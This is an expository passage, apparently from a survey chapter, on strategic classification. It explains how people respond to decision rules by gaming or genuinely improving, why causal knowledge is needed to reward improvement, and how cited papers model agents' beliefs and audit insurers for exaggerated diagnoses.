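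The difficult quantity is $\mathbb{E}[Y_{X := x'} \mid X = x]$, the average outcome under $x'$ for people who actually had $x$. An experiment gives $\mathbb{E}[Y_{X := x'}]$, the average for everybody, and ordinary records give $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x']$, the average for people who actually had $x'$.

When there are only two options, we can combine the two sources. Suppose half of all applicants have taken a practice course. Their average skill is 3, and the average for the others is 1. A randomised trial finds that average skill would be 1.5 if nobody took the course and 2.25 if everybody did. Let $a$ be the average skill that course-takers would have had without the course, and $b$ the average that the others would have had with it:

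$$1.5 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad 2.25 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

This gives $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$. The course raised the skill of those who took it by 1. If a classifier leads all of the others to take it, they will gain 0.5 each. An estimate of that gain from the raw difference between the groups would have been 2, and an estimate from the trial's average effect would have been 0.75.

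With three or more levels of practice, each equation has more than one unknown, so this method no longer works. It also fails if we want the effect for people with a particular test score, because the score contains information about their noise. Plečko and colleagues give an example in which even unlimited experiments don't help. In terms of practice and skill, it compares two models:

$$Y = X + U \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = X + (-1)^X U$$

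where $X$ is 0 or 1, and $U$ is standard normal and independent of $X$. The models are identical for people who don't practise. For people who do, skill is $1 + U$ in the first model and $1 - U$ in the second. Since $U$ is symmetric around zero, both models predict the same records and the same experimental results. But a person with no practice and a skill of 0.5 would reach 1.5 by practising in the first model and stay at 0.5 in the second.

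The average effect of practice is 1 in both models, so a classifier that led everyone to practise would have the same $I(f)$ in both, but one that leads only some people to practise may have a different $I(f)$ in each. In the second model, a person gains $1 - 2U$ from practice, so someone who is already good without it gains less than average and may get worse. If the people just below the threshold are like this, $I(f)$ could be negative even though practice helps on average in every experiment. To rule this out, we have to assume something about the equation, such as that noise is added to the effect of practice.

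### How gaming and causal change shift the data

Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that gaming and causal change have different effects on the data collected after people respond. They divide features into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and correlative ones, which don't affect it but are correlated with hidden causes. In their model, changing a causal feature never alters a correlative one, so a test score that rises with practice doesn't fit neatly into either group.

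Gaming changes the relationship between the feature and the outcome, because people change their features while their outcomes stay the same. In the earlier example, the employer's threshold of 3 led everyone with a score between 0.5 and 3 to move up to exactly 3. In the three-equation model, people who scored 3 on their own had an average skill of 2. If those who move up raise their scores directly, their average skill is about 1.

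The employer can calculate this in advance, given the original distribution of scores and skill and a correct model of how people respond. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that when a classifier uses only correlative features, the original distribution is enough to construct the most accurate classifier possible. New data don't remove the remaining error, because people who started with different scores now look the same.

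A classifier that uses only causal features can instead leave the relationship between practice and skill unchanged. This happens if practice is independent of all the hidden causes of skill, because people who move from one unit of practice to two will then have the same distribution of skill as people who started at two. Only the number of people at each level of practice changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. The employer's old prediction remains correct on average, although it may be poor at levels of practice that were rare in the old data.

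The model in which wealth pays for practice violates the independence condition. In that model, people who had two units of practice from the start have an average skill of 3. Someone who moves from one unit to two has an expected skill of $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$, because their expected wealth is still that of a person with one unit. The old prediction is now too high for everyone who moved up, just as it would be after gaming, so an employer who sees this error can't conclude that applicants cheated.

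Horowitz and Rosenfeld also trained a classifier that anticipates both kinds of change, and tested it on card fraud and spam data. On the fraud data, it was 87.8% accurate after users responded, compared with 78.4% for a method that anticipates responses but assumes outcomes stay fixed. It also led to a net improvement in outcomes for 12.2% of users, compared with 0.8%. But users put more effort into changing their features, and their average welfare, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.65 instead of −0.16.

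For the spam data, Horowitz and Rosenfeld built in a causal feature that helps up to a point and then does harm. Under the method that assumes fixed outcomes, users changed the feature past that point, and 7.2% of them went from a good outcome to a bad one. The method's accuracy was 91.2% when calculated as if outcomes stayed fixed, but its real accuracy was 84.0%. These results illustrate how a wrong causal assumption can go unnoticed, but they aren't evidence about how real people respond, because Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated every response and computed the new outcomes from a function they had trained.

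They also tested a classifier that treats some causal features as correlative and vice versa. Accuracy fell slowly as the number of these mistakes rose. It fell much faster when they dropped the same features, so a decision-maker who is unsure whether a few features are causal or correlative may do better to guess than to drop them.

### When causal features leave no errors

Góis and colleagues' zero-error theorem for classifiers that use only causes of the outcome has four conditions:

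- The causal features and the hidden cause completely determine the outcome.
- The score that determines the outcome changes continuously with the causal features, and raising a given feature never makes it worse, whatever the value of the hidden cause. (A feature may instead work in the opposite direction, as long as it does so for everyone.)
- From any point where the outcome depends on the hidden cause, a change of limited size leads to a point where the outcome is good for everyone.
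- The cost of a change is its distance, and agents are willing to pay enough to make the longest change required.

The third condition excludes our three-equation model. Because $U_Y$ is normally distributed there, it is unbounded, and no amount of practice guarantees any particular level of skill.

If the conditions hold, the classifier accepts only people whose outcome is good for every possible value of the hidden cause, so it doesn't matter whether that cause also affects the features or whether people draw a new value of it after responding. The classifier also stays free of errors if people become willing to do more to be accepted.

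However, the theorem only proves that such a classifier exists, and a hidden common cause can make it hard to find. Take the earlier borrowers, who repay if their income plus $u$ is at least 0, where $u$ is hidden and either −1 or 1. Suppose those with $u = -1$ come from poorer families, and none of them has an income above 0.5. Everyone in the lender's records with an income above 0.5 has therefore repaid, and the lender may conclude that 0.5 is a safe threshold. The poorer borrowers will then raise their income to just above 0.5, get the loan and default, because they needed an income of at least 1 to repay.

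Góis and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with one causal feature, one spurious feature and a hidden cause with two values. They searched for the linear classifier that made the fewest errors after agents responded to it. As agents became willing to put more effort into changing their features, the best classifier's weight on the spurious feature shrank, eventually to zero. When agents were willing to put in more effort than expected, classifiers that used the spurious feature made more errors, while those that used only the causal feature remained accurate.

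A second theorem covers outcomes that remain partly random. It measures error by cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving a low probability to the outcome that occurs. Among classifiers that use only causes, the one with the lowest error on data from before agents respond also has limited error afterwards. The limit is set by the uncertainty in the hidden cause and the remaining randomness of the outcome. No such limit exists for classifiers that also use spurious features, because agents can make those features arbitrarily misleading.

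Unlike the zero-error result, this result requires the hidden cause to be independent of the causal features. The proof assumes that the average outcome at each level of the causal features is the same before and after people respond. This holds in Góis and colleagues' graph, where the hidden cause affects only the spurious feature and the outcome. It fails when wealth also pays for practice, for the same reason that covariate shift fails.

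### Ranking agents when the amount of gaming is unknown

When the outcome is settled, every response that changes the prediction is gaming, but the amount of gaming can still be hard to measure. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in the American health insurance scheme described earlier, where insurers can earn more by exaggerating diagnoses. The government sees the reports but not the true diagnoses.

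In their model, an insurer whose customers have a diagnosis at a true rate $d^*$ chooses the rate $d$ that it reports. It does so by maximising

$$R(d) - \lambda\, c(d - d^*)$$

where $R$ is the payment, $c$ is the cost of exaggerating, and $\lambda$ measures the insurer's reluctance to game. All insurers have the same $R$ and $c$, but each has its own $\lambda$. If $R(d) = d$ and $c$ is the square of the exaggeration, the insurer reports $d^* + 1/(2\lambda)$.

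Someone who sees only the reported rate can't work out $\lambda$, because a high rate could come from a reluctant insurer with sick customers or an eager one with healthy customers. Chang and colleagues prove that reports determine only a lower limit for $\lambda$, which is the true value if none of the customers has the illness. They give an example with two insurers:

| Insurer | True rate | $\lambda$ | Reported rate | Lower limit for $\lambda$ |
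|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 10 | 10% | 5 |
| Second | 12% | 30 | 13.7% | 3.66 |

The first insurer exaggerates three times as much as the second, but an auditor who relied on the lower limits would wrongly conclude that the second is more willing to game, and would investigate it instead.

The solution is to compare what the two insurers would report about the same customers. For the first insurer's customers, the second would report $0.05 + 1/60$, or 6.7%, instead of 10%. Chang and colleagues prove that such comparisons always rank insurers correctly but don't reveal any insurer's $\lambda$. The researchers treat the insurer as a treatment and the reported diagnosis as its effect, and estimate the missing reports from similar customers of other insurers.

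Hidden causes are a problem here too, because the records must include everything that affects both a customer's choice of insurer and their diagnosis. Each type of customer must also have some chance of being with each insurer. If the records leave out body weight, and one company attracts heavier customers, its higher rate of diabetes will look like gaming. The method also attributes every remaining difference between companies to gaming, although a company might report more diagnoses because its doctors are better at finding them.

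Chang and colleagues first tested the causal method on simulated data with 20 agents, where all of these assumptions hold. When agents had very different customers, auditing the seven agents it ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that flags unusual records. Ranking agents by their reported rates alone could do worse than choosing at random. When agents had similar customers, the causal method had no advantage over flagging unusual records.

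They then applied it to the records of 37,893 people in Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Since data from private insurers aren't widely available, they treated each US state as an agent. They ranked the states by how often providers diagnosed diabetes without complications, after adjusting for patients' demographics and earlier diagnoses. The true ranking is unknown, so they checked whether theirs correlated with 104 other statistics about health care in each state.

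Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of for-profit care, which researchers already suspected of encouraging exaggerated diagnoses. But the correlations were weak, between 0.22 and 0.29, and only one of the five had a p-value below 0.05. With 104 statistics, we would expect about five p-values that low by chance. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that differences in the quality of care could explain the pattern as well as gaming could.

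## What agents are assumed to know

Applicants, like the employer, can be wrong about what causes what. An applicant chooses her response based on her beliefs about the classifier and about how practice, skill and scores are connected. Models of strategic classification make very different assumptions about those beliefs.

### From the classifier alone to the whole graph

In the 2016 model, agents know the classifier and the cost function. Hardt and colleagues also describe an idealised version in which agents know the true labels and the distribution of features, but this doesn't change their best response, because its formula contains only the classifier and the cost. Miller and colleagues keep this formula but allow agents to respond imperfectly, as long as their payoff reaches a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff. That payoff still leaves out downstream effects, so the relaxed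 model covers careless agents but not agents who understand the causal graph.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld draw separate graphs for the true causes, for what the decision-maker perceives and for what users perceive. Users consider only the classifier and the cost, but their outcomes still change if they happen to alter a causal feature.

At the other extreme, Yan and colleagues assume that agents know the whole causal graph. For example, a PhD applicant knows that a maths course will improve her reasoning, which will improve both her research ability and her score on the GRE, an American admissions test. She also knows that practising GRE questions may improve only her score. Yan and colleagues defend the assumption by citing principal-agent models in economics, where the agent normally knows more than the principal. Agents in earlier models already knew their own true features, which the principal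 did not.

This advantage may not extend to knowledge of causes. An applicant knows better than the employer how much she has practised, but an employer with thousands of records may be better able to estimate how much a unit of practice usually adds to a score. Yan and colleagues' agents also need to know the equations and their own noise terms, as well as the graph, to work out their best response. In the model where practice amplifies good and bad habits, an applicant would have to know which kind she has.

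Efthymiou and colleagues assume something in between. Their agents know which arrows exist in the causal graph but can be unsure how strong they are and what the classifier is. They acknowledge that even this may credit agents with too much knowledge when there are many features.

### Belief and intent

Both definitions of improvement depend on the changes an agent makes and on the true causal model, not on her intentions or beliefs, including her beliefs about the model.

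So people can improve or game without intending to. Suppose an applicant practises to fool the employer, believing that practice teaches nothing but tricks for passing the test. He becomes more skilled anyway, so his response counts as improvement under both definitions. Another applicant buys the expensive degree because she believes the school will teach her the job. Her skill doesn't change, so her response counts as gaming under both definitions.

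This departs from the everyday meaning of "gaming". Hardt and colleagues describe it informally as the strategic use of methods that break no rules but give someone "an unintended advantage". Whoever set the rule did not intend the advantage, but "strategic" suggests that the agent knows what she is doing. Miller and colleagues add that the labels "improvement" and "gaming" often carry a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of the system's operator. The sincere degree-buyer misleads the employer as much as a cynical one, but it would be odd to blame her.

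Beliefs still matter a great deal, because they determine what people do. Take the employer who rewards applicants 1 per point of their score, with additive changes and squared costs. As we saw earlier, an applicant who thinks practice doesn't affect the test works only on the test, while one who knows its effect also practises. More generally, suppose an applicant believes that a unit of practice adds $\theta$ points to her score. She maximises

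$$\theta a_X + a_Z - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_X^2 + a_Z^2)$$

and chooses $(a_X, a_Z) = (\theta, 1)$. A unit of practice really adds 1 to skill, so her skill rises by $\theta$, and $I(f)$ equals the average of $\theta$ among applicants. The classifier, the graph and the costs are the same whatever $\theta$ is.

An employer who cared only about $I(f)$ would gain from applicants who overrate practice, and so would have a reason to exaggerate its effect. An applicant who believes $\theta = 2$ becomes 2 units more skilled, but her score rises by 3 at a cost of 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. With the correct belief, she would have gained 1.

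The formula uses only the applicant's belief about how practice affects her score, so it doesn't matter whether she thinks practice makes her more skilled.

### When agents are unsure

In Efthymiou and colleagues' model, the classifier adds up weighted features and accepts everyone above a threshold. A rejected agent knows the amount $\alpha$ by which she fell short. A borrower, for instance, may know her credit score and the bank's cut-off but not how the bank calculates the score. The agent's beliefs about the classifier's weights and the strengths of the arrows follow normal distributions.

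What she needs to know about each feature is its total contribution to her score per unit of effort. These contributions form the list $g = Th$, where $h$ contains the classifier's weights and $T$ is the matrix that adds up effects along paths. She then looks for the cheapest effort $e$ that she expects to succeed with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\min_e \; \text{Cost}(e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(g \cdot e \ge \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

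Unlike the agents in earlier sections, she never gives up because acceptance costs too much. If $g$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the condition becomes

$$\mu \cdot e - z\sqrt{e^\top \Sigma\, e} \;\ge\; \alpha$$

where $z$ depends on how confident she wants to be, and is 1.645 for 95%. Her expected gain has to cover the shortfall plus a safety margin, which grows with her uncertainty about the features she relies on.

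Suppose the applicant who is one point short knows that the employer uses only the test score, so a direct change of one point is certain to add a point. She expects a unit of practice to add one point too, but isn't sure. Her cost is $\sqrt{a_X^2 + a_Z^2}$, and she wants to be 95% confident of passing.

| Standard deviation of her belief about practice | Practice, and gain in skill | Direct change to the score |
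|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The expected and true effects of practice are the same in every row, so doubt alone moves her from an even split to pure gaming. Doubt will often reduce improvement in this way, because improvement tends to affect the score through a longer chain of causes than a direct change does.

Efthymiou and colleagues prove a general version for costs of this kind. If the agent's uncertainties about different contributions are uncorrelated, her effort on feature $i$ is

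$$e_i = \frac{\lambda \mu_i}{k_1 + k_2 \Sigma_{ii}}$$

where $\lambda$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are positive numbers that depend on the whole problem. Agents therefore prefer features with high expected importance and low variance, which, as Efthymiou and colleagues point out, may not be the features the decision-maker wants them to work on. If all the variances are equal, only expected importance matters.

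Classifiers are commonly kept secret. Hardt and colleagues report that fear of gaming is a frequent argument for secrecy, especially in credit scoring, but they object that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Efthymiou and colleagues' result gives another reason for caution, since secrecy can do harm even when the rule stays hidden. Secrecy helps if it makes people unsure about the features they could game, but does harm if it makes them unsure about the features that would improve the outcome.

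Doubt also changes what agents do when effort is proportional to the amounts changed. An agent who knows everything can put all her effort into one feature, but an unsure agent may spread it across several. Suppose two features each have an expected contribution of 1 per unit of effort, with independent standard deviations of 0.3, and the unsure agent is again one point short and wants 95% confidence. Relying on one feature takes 1.97 units of effort, while splitting the effort equally takes 1.54.

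Uncertainty about whether practice helps can limit an agent's confidence of passing, however much she practises. If practice is her only option, and her belief about its effect has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, she sees a 16% chance that it doesn't help at all, so she can't be more than 84% confident of passing.

### When the best response is hard to compute

These problems are easy to solve because they are convex. If two plans meet the condition, so does any mixture of them, and an agent who keeps making small improvements to a plan can't get stuck at one that is only locally best. Efthymiou and colleagues prove this for agents who want at least an even chance of passing and are unsure about either the classifier or the strengths of the arrows, but not both. For uncertain strengths, the proof needs another condition that they don't state, because an action's total effect may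 not be Gaussian even when each strength is. For example, if a scholarship affects practice, practice affects the score, and both strengths are uncertain, the scholarship's total effect is a product of two Gaussian quantities, which isn't Gaussian.

The problem also stops being convex when agents are unsure about both the classifier and the strengths, because each contribution is then the product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain strength. Efthymiou and colleagues show this with a one-feature example in which the weight and the strength are both standard normal. But the agent's chance of success in that example never exceeds one half, so it leaves open whether the problem is convex for agents who want a higher chance.

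A second example shows that an even mix of two acceptable plans can be unacceptable. Suppose each of two activities is certain to add one point per unit. Each also changes a different feature by an unknown amount per unit, and the classifier gives that feature an unknown weight. All four unknowns are independent and standard normal. An applicant is 0.9 points short and wants at least a 60% chance of passing. One unit of either activity gives her a 61% chance, but half a unit of each gives her only 59%.

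Non-convex problems can be impractical to solve when there are many features. If a computer can't easily find the best response, we have less reason to expect real applicants to find it.

### Causes that the decision-maker doesn't want changed

Efthymiou and colleagues mainly study how much effort goes to the features the decision-maker marks as desirable, measured by the ratio $\beta$ introduced earlier. $\beta$ is a ratio of the lengths of two vectors of changes, so the values for desirable and undesirable features don't add up to 1, although the paper describes it as a fraction of total effort. At $\beta = 0.5$, undesirable effort is 1.7 times as large as desirable effort.

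Efthymiou and colleagues say that changes to proxies are generally undesirable, but changes to causes can be too. In the earlier heart disease example, lowering cholesterol with medication is improvement under both definitions, but a doctor may prefer a better diet because it is easier to sustain and the medication can have serious side effects. A follow-up paper, *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025), gives a similar example. A clickbait title may make a video more popular, which is the outcome a platform predicts, but a platform full of such titles may lose the respect of advertisers.

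The problem in both cases may be that the outcome is too narrow. If the doctor's outcome were the patient's overall health, side effects would count against the medication, and the effect-based definition might favour diet without an extra label. When the outcome is heart disease alone, someone has to specify the preference for diet separately.

An agent who knows everything, and whose cost is the length of the change, divides her effort in proportion to total contributions. The decision-maker can then calculate $\beta$ directly, but finding a classifier with a high $\beta$ is difficult when several features are desirable. For example, with two desirable features and one undesirable one, rules with contributions of 1, 0 and 1 and of 0, 1 and 1 each have a $\beta$ of 0.71. Their average, with contributions of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, has a $\beta$ of only 0.58. This difficulty disappears if the decision-maker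 marks just one feature as desirable, at least for a range of cost functions that includes this one.

### The cardiovascular case study

Efthymiou and colleagues tested their model of uncertain agents on a simulated doctor and patients. Four lifestyle features are desirable to change: alcohol, diet, physical activity and smoking. Four medical conditions are less desirable to change directly: diabetes, hyperlipidaemia (high levels of fats such as cholesterol in the blood), hypertension (high blood pressure) and obesity. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is healthiest. All eight are causes of cardiovascular disease in the graph, so every response would count as improvement under the position-based definition.

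The strengths of the arrows come from a 2024 medical study in which experts rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely each link was to be causal. Efthymiou and colleagues kept the links that experts on balance considered causal and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The 0.84 for the effect of diet on diabetes therefore means that experts strongly agreed there is an effect, but the simulation uses it as the size of the effect.

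Since doctors can't easily observe how people live, and patients often misreport it, the classifier uses only the four conditions. Patients know the graph and the strengths exactly, but not the classifier's weights. Efthymiou and colleagues tried four beliefs about these weights. In each, patients expect a weight of 1 on one condition and 0 on the others, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for all four weights. The last column below gives the $\beta$ that their formulas imply when $\sigma = 0$.

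| Condition expected to count | Alcohol | Diet | Activity | Smoking | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Hyperlipidaemia | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hypertension | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Obesity | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 |

Patients put substantial effort into lifestyle even though the classifier gives it no weight. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it depends heavily on the cost function. No single lifestyle change contributes as much as changing the condition directly, which contributes 1. Patients still put effort into lifestyle because it has four features and the assumed costs favour spreading effort. If costs were proportional and equal across features, a patient with no uncertainty would change only the condition, and $\beta$ would be 0.

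As $\sigma$ rises, $\beta$ falls for all four beliefs. A healthier lifestyle affects several conditions at once, so its contribution to the score depends on several uncertain weights, and treating one condition becomes the safer choice. The paper shows this only in graphs, but we can calculate an example from its numbers. For a patient who expects hypertension to count and wants to be 84% confident, $\beta$ drops from 0.85 to about 0.64 when $\sigma$ goes from 0 to 0.5. Her effort on diet starts almost equal to her effort on smoking but falls to less than half of it, because diet affects all four conditions. Once $\sigma$ reaches 1, no plan can make her 84% confident.

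In the same calculation, the patient's best response includes directly making her diabetes, hyperlipidaemia and obesity worse, each by roughly a fifth of the amount by which she directly improves her hypertension. She thinks the classifier is as likely to penalise better health in those three conditions as to reward it, so she cancels some of the benefit of her new lifestyle. No real patient would believe this, but the fall in $\beta$ doesn't depend on these changes, since forbidding them still leaves $\beta$ at about 0.64.

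Patients who accept a higher risk of failure put more of their effort into lifestyle, and for those who accept an even chance of failure, $\sigma$ makes no difference. The size of the shortfall affects how much effort patients make but not how they divide it. The simulation measures effort and not disease, so we can't tell how much any of these responses would reduce cardiovascular risk.

### Learning the rule from other people

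The model doesn't include an account of how agents form their Gaussian beliefs. In the follow-up paper, each agent learns about the classifier by fitting a linear rule to the features and scores of some people in her own group. If several rules fit equally well, she picks the one with the smallest weights, so she assumes that a feature doesn't affect the score if it never varies among those people.

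Suppose the employer gives one point for each unit of practice and one for each point on the test. In one group, everybody has practised an average amount, so members can't learn the weight on practice from their results and assume it is zero. They know that practice raises test scores, so with the earlier squared costs each of them still adds one unit of practice, and also adds one point to the test score directly. In a second group, where practice varies, people learn both weights and add two units of practice, so their skill rises twice as much under the same classifier.

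Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata study how much accuracy a decision-maker must give up to make such incentives more equal. In their experiments, the loss was greatest when the existing differences between groups were in the features marked as desirable. They also cite Yahav Bechavod and colleagues, who found that when groups differ in certain ways, the decision-maker's best policy can lead people to make changes that worsen their true outcomes.

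People may not use the rule well even if it is published. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model agents who misjudge how much each feature counts, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. In their user study, most participants responded sub-optimally even after being told how important each feature was, which is one argument for telling people directly what to change.

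## Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

Telling people what to change only helps if the decision-maker knows which changes work. The main theorem of Miller and colleagues shows that anyone with a general method for finding classifiers that lead to improvement could use it to work out which way the arrows in a causal graph point. Data on how features vary together often can't determine these directions, so the method would need causal knowledge from another source.

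### The good incentives problem

Miller and colleagues call this task the *good incentives problem*. A procedure receives the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with the agents' cost function, but not the causal graph. It must return a classifier with $I(f) > 0$, meaning that agents' responses raise the average outcome, or report failure if no such classifier exists.

To see why the distribution may not be enough, suppose half of a software company's applicants contribute to open-source projects. Of the contributors, 80% are skilled, compared with 20% of the others. Two causal models fit these data perfectly:

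- Contributing makes people skilled. If everyone contributed, the share of skilled applicants would rise from 50% to 80%.
- Being skilled leads people to contribute. If everyone contributed, the share would stay at 50%.

Suppose applicants can change only their contributions. If contributing makes people skilled, the solver should return a classifier that rewards contributing, but if skill leads people to contribute, it should report failure. The solver receives the same inputs in both cases, so it can't be right in both without further information, such as the result of an experiment.

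The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The graph has no cycles and the noise terms are independent. This excludes hidden common causes, such as unrecorded family wealth that affects both practice and skill.
- Every variable is bounded.
- We know which pairs of variables have an arrow between them, but not which way it points. This set of undirected links is called the *skeleton* of the graph.
- For every arrow, some intervention on the cause raises the average of the effect. The intervention can differ from person to person, depending on their other features and on the current value of the cause.

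### The proof for one link

Suppose we know that contributions and skill are linked, and we have a solver. We give it a problem in which skill is the outcome, changing contributions is free, and any other change costs $2B$, where $B$ is the largest value that any variable can take. For example, if variables run from 0 to 10, a classifier can award at most 10, and any other change costs 20. An agent who makes such a change ends up with at most −10, but would get at least 0 by doing nothing, so agents will change only their contributions.

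If skill causes contributions, then contributions can't cause skill, even indirectly, because that would create a cycle. Changing contributions therefore has no effect on anyone's skill, so $I(f) = 0$ for every classifier, and the solver must report failure.

If contributions cause skill, the fourth assumption guarantees that some change in contributions raises average skill. Let $t(v)$ be the contribution level this change sets for an applicant with features $v$. A classifier can bring everyone to that level by awarding 1 to applicants whose contributions equal $t(v)$ and 0 to everyone else. Moving there has no cost and gives a payoff of 1, while any other response gives 0 or less. Even agents who settle for a small fraction of the best possible payoff will therefore move to $t(v)$. Since improvement is possible, the solver can't report failure.

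We can therefore determine the direction of the arrow from whether the solver reports failure, without examining the classifier it returns or trying it on anyone.

### Why the proof copies a feature

The classifier in this argument needs each applicant's features from before she responded. Suppose the helpful change is for each applicant to make ten more contributions. After people respond, the classifier receives only the new totals, so it can't distinguish someone who went from 20 to 30 from someone who had 30 all along.

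Miller and colleagues solve this by adding a feature to the data that is an exact copy of the contributions. Changing the copy costs $2B$, so agents don't change it, and the classifier can check whether the new total equals the copy plus ten.

The copy works only because of how the model treats agents. The copy's structural equation sets it equal to contributions, so an intervention on contributions should also change the copy. But the agents' payoff, $f(v + a)$, uses the old value of every feature they didn't change directly. If agents and classifiers took downstream effects into account, the proof would need a record that stays fixed, such as a count dated before the company announced its rule.

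### From one link to the whole graph

We need one call to the solver for each link, because if the arrow doesn't point one way, it must point the other. The table shows the four calls for the hiring graph, assuming we have data on every variable, including family wealth.

| Link | Outcome in the call | Free to change | Solver's answer | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and skill | Skill | Practice | A classifier | Practice → skill |
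| Score and skill | Skill | Score | Failure | Skill → score |
| Wealth and skill | Skill | Wealth | A classifier | Wealth → skill |
| Degree and wealth | Wealth | Degree | Failure | Wealth → degree |

The solver has to handle even the problem in the last row, where family wealth is the outcome and skill is one of the features. No employer would want to solve that problem, but the theorem requires a solver that works for any outcome and any cost function.

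We need the skeleton because practice also raises the score, through skill. A solver would find a classifier for practice and score too, although no arrow joins them. Yan and colleagues consider needing the skeleton a mild requirement, since existing algorithms can estimate it from data under certain faithfulness assumptions.

In this graph, a faithful distribution would already determine three of the four arrows. Practice and wealth are independent in the population, but among equally skilled applicants, those who practised less tend to be wealthier. This pattern arises only if both arrows point into skill. Practice is also independent of the score among equally skilled applicants, so the arrow between skill and score must point to the score.

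Whether getting a degree is gaming depends on the direction of the arrow between wealth and the degree, which the data don't determine. If degrees made families wealthier, and wealth raised skill, the degree would be an ancestor of skill. Here we can infer the direction by common sense, because the family's money came before the degree.

### Where the fourth assumption holds

Miller and colleagues prove that the fourth assumption holds in additive noise models with faithful distributions. In these models, each variable is a function of its direct causes plus a noise term. For a single cause, moving everyone to the value where the function is highest is enough, as we saw earlier.

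With several causes, the best value of one may depend on the others. But in an additive model, we can use a person's features to recover the noise term of each of the outcome's ancestors, by subtracting the effect of that ancestor's direct causes from its value. We can then work out her outcome under each value of the cause, up to a noise term that the change doesn't affect. Faithfulness ensures that the cause's value affects the outcome for at least some people, so choosing the best value for each person raises the average outcome.

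The proof has a small gap. It assumes that the cause is independent of the noise in the outcome's other ancestors, which is false if, for example, recorded family wealth affects both practice and skill. We can close the gap by comparing only people with the same values of the direct causes of practice, in this case people whose families are equally wealthy.

This result also does not match the theorem, which requires bounded variables. The definition of an additive noise model requires a strictly positive density, which taken literally makes every value possible. We can avoid the conflict by making all other changes impossible instead of heavily penalizing them.

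When the fourth assumption fails, the procedure can infer an arrow in the wrong direction. The earlier training method, which suits half of the applicants and confuses the other half, so that $Y = \varepsilon X$, is an example. If training is the only feature, no classifier can raise average skill. The solver correctly reports failure, which leads us to conclude wrongly that skill causes training.

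Adding a test that measures skill exactly would fix this. As we saw earlier, such a test makes improvement possible, so the solver would have to return a classifier.

### Cost functions that rise with the outcome

Some models build the same causal knowledge into the cost function. They assume that a change costs more the more it raises the true outcome, and that a change costs nothing if it doesn't raise the outcome at all. Miller and colleagues call such cost functions *outcome-monotonic*. They require

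$$c(a; v) = 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathbb{E}[Y_{V := v + a} \mid V = v] \le \mathbb{E}[Y \mid V = v]$$

and also that one change costs no more than another exactly when it leads to an expected outcome that is no higher. As written, these conditions conflict if two changes lower the outcome by different amounts, because both must be free and yet have different costs. The second condition makes sense only for changes that raise the outcome.

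In the hiring example, an outcome-monotonic cost function would assign a positive cost to practising, and a higher cost to two units of practice than to one. It would assign zero cost to getting leaked questions or a degree from the expensive school. These costs are closer to a list of how much each change improves skill than to real prices.

Constructing such a function from data is therefore another way to orient a causal graph. With skill again as the outcome and changes allowed only to contributions, every change must have zero cost if skill causes contributions, but at least one must have a positive cost for someone if contributions cause skill. One call per link again orients the whole graph. This proof doesn't need a copied feature, because it involves no classifier or responses.

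You can learn a lot from a single outcome-monotonic cost function. Miller and colleagues give an example with $n$ features that affect the outcome linearly and don't affect each other, and $m$ features that don't affect the outcome. Finding the cost of raising each feature by one unit, and of lowering it by one unit, takes $2(n + m)$ evaluations of the function.

Suppose that a unit of practice adds 1 to skill, a unit of lost sleep takes away 0.5, and the test score has no effect on skill. Six evaluations are then enough:

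| Feature | Cost of raising it | Cost of lowering it | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Positive | 0 | Positive |
| Lost sleep | 0 | Positive | Negative |
| Score | 0 | 0 | None |

With more evaluations, we could also find the relative sizes of the effects. Adding one unit of practice would cost the same as reducing lost sleep by two units, because each change raises skill by 1.

Miller and colleagues find versions of this assumption in three earlier papers, including Braverman and Garg's. Two of the papers rank changes by the predicted probability of a good outcome. This ranking gives an outcome-monotonic cost function only if the prediction remains correct after people respond, and one of the two papers explicitly assumes that it does.

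### What one successful classifier reveals

The theorem applies to a solver that works for every outcome and every cost function. An employer has one outcome and one group of applicants, whose costs it can't choose, so a single successful classifier needn't reveal the causal graph.

A classifier's success in encouraging improvement doesn't show that the features it uses are causes. In an earlier example, a classifier that used only the test score raised skill, because practising made it easier to raise the score directly. An employer who saw skill rise could conclude only that at least one of the features people changed, perhaps one the classifier doesn't use, is an ancestor of skill, not that the score causes skill.

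A classifier can also succeed when its designer is wrong about the graph. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, their method improved 23% of people when the designer knew the whole graph. When the designer instead mistook a manipulable feature for an improvable one and treated a proxy for an improvable feature as manipulable, the improvement rate stayed relatively high, with little loss of accuracy.

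A designer may also succeed by guessing. The software company could reward contributions without knowing whether they cause skill. If they do, skill will rise; otherwise it will stay the same. Always rewarding contributions therefore produces improvement whenever improvement is possible, but the company can't tell in advance when it will fail. In this example, the company needs causal knowledge only because it must report failure correctly.

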